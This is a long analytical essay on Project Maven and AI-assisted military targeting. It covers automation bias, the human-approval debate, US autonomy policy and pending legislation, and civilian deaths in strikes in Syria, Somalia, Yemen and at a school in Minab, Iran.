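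Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) questions whether approval is enough. Working fast leaves less time to verify a target and assess the likely harm to civilians, and automation bias and opaque models weaken the judgment of the person responsible for applying the law. The organization argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. Consistent with this concern, an officer quoted by Kraus described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

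The approver still carries the responsibility. *Rules of engagement* (Cullen, 2026) notes that "just following orders" is no defense for a war crime, so following a machine's recommendation should not be one either. But a soldier may lack the information or authority to challenge a target that AI selected. Cullen asks whether responsibility then moves up the chain of command, and where it would stop. Whitworth said that the commander remains accountable. That is reasonable if the commander set the pace and accepted the risk, though a court would need records showing who knew what.

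There is little direct evidence about how often soldiers defer to the software, but *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) shows how researchers can measure such deference. Participants made an identification, then could revise it after receiving a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A control group received no suggestion. The researchers varied how much testing or training the adviser supposedly had, and whether the suggestion was right. A participant who abandons a correct answer after bad advice from the algorithm is showing automation bias, while one who ignores its good advice may be showing the opposite fault, algorithm aversion. The researchers saw an advantage in avoiding experts, whose training might affect the results, but the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how trained officers behave.

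*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. The cadets had better-calibrated views of AI and were less prone to automation bias. The paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they are the best evidence for Whitworth's side of the argument. They suggest that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce automation bias. However, Whitworth's course on responsible AI was for people who touched Maven's code, while many of those approving targets work for the military commands.

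Cadets in an experiment are also in a very different position from an officer approving the two-hundredth target of a shift. According to the paper, a military can also go wrong even if its officers are not biased. If standard procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justifies, an operator who follows them will trust it too much, and senior leaders will be at fault.

There is some evidence from the field that users notice poor performance. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had seen an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and had worked with developers to improve it. But a decline across many images is easier to spot than one wrong label when the algorithm is otherwise working well.

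### The Lantos Commission hearing

On 16 September 2026, ten months after Whitworth left NGA, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the House of Representatives heard several of these arguments at a hearing on military AI in general. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the testimony of three of the witnesses.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person making the final decision often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. She cited Ukraine, where AI had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. Minutes can be enough to assess a clear image of a tank, and a slow decision can let a rocket launcher fire first. Her argument is stronger when one person supervises several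 systems at once, the case she particularly questioned.

Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that the speed of the process can make it hard to establish whether a person exercised real discernment before a strike. Software that logs what each user opened, and for how long, would give investigators more evidence than phone calls and printouts. But someone would have to keep the logs and let investigators see them, and Central Command's answer about the 2024 strikes gives reason to doubt that this would happen.

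Joseph Chapa, a scholar of military ethics and a former officer, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. Chapa wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterward. When a system relies on statistical inference, small changes in the input can produce very different outputs. NGA's model cards and accreditation address some of these questions, but they assess the model before use and cannot be used to reconstruct a particular strike. Chapa also called for specialized training for targeting personnel, which the West Point results support.

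Klasing's organization, Amnesty International, went further in its *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026), issued with other groups in June, calling on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the military "kill chain", another name for the targeting cycle. Supporters of Maven answer that people make fatal mistakes too. A member of the Maven team who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot. He may be right about that attack, but he also claimed that "the machine can't be worse than a human", which the accuracy figures for tanks in snow contradict.

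### Whether Maven is a weapon

Palantir denies that the Maven Smart System is a weapons system. According to Kraus, General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was one and added that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Emelia Probasco also considers it a weapons system. She favors wider use of the platform and wants the military to back it with the kind of training and doctrine it provides for weapons. Her 2024 paper called it a decision support system. Both descriptions can be right, since the platform recommends targets and also transmits the order to strike them.

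The label matters in practice because of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect the same month NGA took over its part of Maven. It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. It also requires realistic testing, training and doctrine for each system, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit.

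But the directive excludes systems that "are not weapon systems". If Palantir is right, none of those requirements applies to the platform through this directive. If Donahue and Probasco are right, they do apply, and the lack of formal training that Probasco described in 2026 looks like a failure to meet them. Even then, the directive's strictest review probably would not apply to Maven. Three senior officials usually have to approve an autonomous weapon before anyone develops it, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and a system whose user chooses each target would seem to fit that category.

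The review partly supports Whitworth, who said in 2023 that removing the person from targeting would take a conscious decision at the highest levels. It does not address cases where a person stays in place but the time for each decision shrinks from an hour to a minute.

The directive also leaves "appropriate" undefined. It sets no minimum time or information for a decision, and it doesn't require a person to approve every strike. Manson reads the phrase as implying supervision instead of a human decision. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clarify wording it had used since 2012. Some flexibility may be justified, because a ship's crew under missile attack cannot deliberate like planners choosing a building to bomb. The directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, in line with Whitworth's view that autonomy is more acceptable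 in defense.

Many campaigners prefer the standard of "meaningful human control". Cullen explains that the group Article 36 presented it as a framework requiring transparency, accurate information, a chance to intervene, and accountability. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks it would be a useful addition to existing law. The United States opposed such wording at international talks in March 2025, while Whitworth was in office, and again in March 2026. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that American representatives argued that existing law did not require it and that it could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities.

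After Whitworth left, a House committee addressed the gap in its draft of the 2027 defense bill, which would make the Pentagon extend its rules to AI that recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including target development. The argument over whether Maven is a weapon would then matter much less. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the extension a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. William Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight in the same article but feared that Congress might be slow to loosen the rules as the technology improved.

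The Senate committee's draft, approved in June 2026, would spell out what human judgment requires. Operators would need ways to intervene and enough data to monitor a system, and the military would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office that checks these systems faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

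A separate bill from three House members would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would mandate the corroboration that Whitworth described as usual, so commanders could no longer strike an AI-generated target based on a Maven detection alone.

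## Civilian deaths and surveillance

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot count the civilians who have died after a Maven detection. Critics rely on a handful of cases, most from outside Whitworth's time at NGA. The cases in Barisha, Somalia and Kabul happened before he arrived, when a Pentagon team still ran Maven. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, came three months after he left. His tenure includes the disputed strikes of February 2024 and a much deadlier campaign in Yemen. Maven's role in the Yemen campaign, if any, is not public.

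### Barisha, 2019

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the military's surveillance was aimed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle about 300 meters away that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published by Airwars and The Intercept, reports that helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm and some use of his left hand. He told the broadcaster NPR that the two men were driving him home from work at an olive press.

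The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an NPR investigation, the military opened a second review but never released the results. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book.

An accuracy test would count this detection as a success because the model correctly found a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was made by a person who judged the vehicle to be a threat in the middle of a raid. But without Maven, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there. More accurate models, which NGA's accreditation is meant to encourage, would not have helped the three men.

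### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes in the country since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the counts from which the rates below follow:

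| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Deaths rose 3.2-fold because there were 2.4 times as many strikes and each killed, on average, 1.3 times as many civilians. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to the higher toll per strike. One or two very bad strikes could account for the 19 deaths, although the last row of the table suggests the problem was more widespread.

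None of this isolates the effect of AI. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The "before" period includes those nine months, so it mixes two sets of rules. Comparing only those months with the later ones would hold the rules roughly constant but would leave few strikes to compare.

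The "after" period is also mixed, because special operators disconnected Maven at first, so it cannot have contributed to every strike. They later found that it sometimes helped, and Kraus describes a live raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. Even then, most of Maven's detections were wrong, and according to Bot Mutiny's summary, the first models' accuracy was at times below 10 percent. That figure may not apply to Somalia, since Maven's team had trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from there. But the team chose Somalia partly because mistakes seemed to matter less there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

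*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the numbers. If Maven did make individual strikes safer, something else more than offset the benefit. The harm in Somalia might have been worse without Maven, but a claim that it protected civilians there needs evidence beyond these totals. When asked for comment, Palantir called its technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war" but gave no figures in the reply Bot Mutiny quotes.

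Greater accuracy alone may not reduce the death toll, because Maven is also meant to help the military find more targets and strike them sooner. With 2.4 times as many strikes, as in this comparison, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58 percent to keep total deaths from rising.

Outsiders will find it harder to make the same comparison for later years because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, while Whitworth was still at NGA. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that the command counted at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December.

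### Would better AI have prevented the Kabul strike?

In August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified the people it was watching. Maven was not involved. One member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the military in putting AI on drone camera feeds.

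He could be right. A model that distinguishes adults from children might have alerted the crew to children near the target. But correctly marking a car and the people around it would not have shown the crew that those people were harmless. The claim also depends on the crew having a suitable model on that drone and heeding its warning.

The Maven team member who witnessed the 2011 friendly-fire attack made a similar argument. People also failed in Somalia in September 2016, more than a year before Maven arrived, when a US strike killed up to 22 members of friendly forces. Airwars' civilian count would not include them, so a system that prevented such attacks could save lives without changing the totals in the table.

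A Google engineer who had opposed the company's contract told Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this is easy to answer if taken literally, because software can spot a civilian whom a person would miss, but he accepts that the overall effect of automation on civilian deaths is unclear. The Kabul argument concerns one strike that AI might have stopped. To show that Maven saves lives overall, its supporters would also have to count strikes like Barisha, which may not have happened without it.

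### Yemen, 2025

The largest civilian toll the Pentagon has acknowledged from Whitworth's tenure came in Yemen, where US aircraft and ships attacked the Houthis in the spring of 2025. Turse (2026) writes in *Total Whitewash* that the Pentagon's annual casualty report to Congress lists 153 civilians killed and almost 250 wounded. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counts at least 238 killed and 467 injured.

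More than 140 of the acknowledged deaths came from two strikes, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). An official told Turse that one attack on a detention center holding Ethiopian migrants killed 68 people. Planners can choose a fixed site like this from existing records without computer vision, so these deaths are weak evidence against Maven's models, though the same records can reach a commander through the Maven Smart System.

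Meanwhile, the Pentagon was cutting the staff responsible for preventing such deaths. Its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). The center also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made these decisions, not Whitworth. But NGA's standards cover models, and Whitworth's assurances depended on people elsewhere checking what and whom a strike would hit.

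### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the country's south. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to satellite imagery cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts are higher.

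As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Iran school strike. A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, according to NPR (Michigan Public, 2026). The results of a further investigation reached Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the delay since then reflected failures going back years, Egypt Independent reported. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had yet to accept blame directly, and lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections. Because the report has not been published, the account that follows relies on leaks.

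The leaks all describe the target record as out of date. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog summarizes *New York Times* reporting that Central Command drew its coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the school a military site. An analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report relayed by The Decoder, the note went unseen because the relevant computer systems were not connected.

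Accounts of Maven's role in the Minab school strike have changed. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said that early speculation about AI had been wrong. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cited reporting that the attack had not necessarily involved Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relayed a more detailed Bloomberg account from October, based on people involved in the internal review. According to Bloomberg, the Maven Smart System had recommended the school as one of that day's targets, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to the staff cuts.

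These accounts can be reconciled. People let the record go stale, the software appears to have passed it on as a recommendation, and people then failed to check it. Bloomberg's report is the best public evidence that Maven played a role, but the Pentagon has not confirmed it. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person made the final decision. Bloomberg's account doesn't contradict him, and if both are right, the military struck a school even with a human in the loop.

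No account blames a computer vision model for mistaking children for soldiers, so NGA's accreditation scheme would probably not have prevented the strike, but corroborating the target record might have. Intelligence officers are supposed to consult NGA's imagery when a target record is old, and investigators are examining what the agency did, according to Völkerrechtsblog. NGA still handled system administration for the Maven Smart System on the day of the strike; Feinberg's memo moving that work came nine days later.

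The strike happened after Whitworth left, but the error in the record apparently dated from before he arrived and remained after his departure. The record reportedly belonged to another agency, and nothing public shows that he knew of it. Still, he used to warn about this sort of failure. A recent image would have shown the wall, and software that compares old and new images could in principle have flagged the change at thousands of such sites. Maven's supporters can fairly argue that this is a job for more AI. Their case is weaker because the analyst's 2019 note, which did not require AI, did not reach the people choosing targets.

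Legal critics mostly blame the institution. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) groups Minab with Kabul and the 2015 bombing of a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) agrees that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but argues that it can amplify existing failures and make them routine. Bloomberg reported that the system cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which fits that argument because planners have less time to notice an outdated record.

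### Watching the globe

Most of NGA's work never leads to a strike. Whitworth wanted the agency to watch the whole globe constantly, which its analysts could not do by eye. NGA tracked movements at 49,000 airfields, more than three for every employee. Airfields suit computer vision well because runways don't move, aircraft have distinctive outlines, and software can compare today's picture with last week's. A false alarm usually wastes some of an analyst's time.

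NGA also worked on detecting people crossing the southern border of the United States, nearly all of whom are civilians. A detection there is likely to lead to a patrol or an arrest rather than a missile strike, so people have a chance to discover a mistake. But a model that finds a person in an image cannot tell whether that person is a migrant, a rancher or a US citizen out walking.

US law limits what NGA may do with such images at home. Executive Order 12333, which governs the intelligence agencies, and Pentagon rules restrict how NGA collects, keeps and shares information about US citizens and permanent residents. NGA describes its domestic work as support for other federal agencies that have the legal authority for a task and ask for its help, such as after a hurricane.

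That limit should keep NGA from choosing Americans to watch on its own initiative, but it mainly governs who may make a request and for what purpose, and does little to restrict how powerful the tools may be. A request from an agency with authority over the border could satisfy it. The rules on Americans' data are also harder to apply to software that marks everyone in view, because nobody knows whether a detection shows a US citizen until someone investigates.

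Civil-liberties advocates have long objected that surveillance tools built for foreign wars tend to be used later at home. This happened in Baltimore, though neither NGA nor Maven was involved. In 2020 the city's police hired a company to photograph most of the city from aircraft, using a technique its founder had developed for the military in Iraq. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on behalf of local activists, and in 2021 a federal appeals court held that using the images to follow people's movements without a warrant violated the Constitution. The judges were concerned with how much the police could learn by following someone over time. An occasional satellite picture reveals far less, but that difference would shrink as NGA got closer to Whitworth's goal of constant watching.

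### From intercepting boats to destroying them

NGA helped intercept more than three dozen vessels at sea. This is among the more defensible uses of the technology, because a crew that stops a boat can see who is aboard, search it and let it go if the suspicion was wrong.

On 2 September 2025, in the last months of Whitworth's tenure, the US military began destroying boats it said were carrying drugs. Its strikes in the Caribbean and the Pacific killed more than 120 people that year, by The Intercept's count, and more than 220 by August 2026. The administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", and the Pentagon concluded in its casualty report that the 2025 strikes killed no civilians. But according to Turse, a senior Joint Staff officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking.

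Neither the Pentagon nor NGA has acknowledged using Maven in these strikes, and NGA's help with interceptions is not evidence that Maven was used. But even an accurate detection of a boat could not establish whether the people aboard were smugglers or their victims, and a strike kills the people who could have been questioned.
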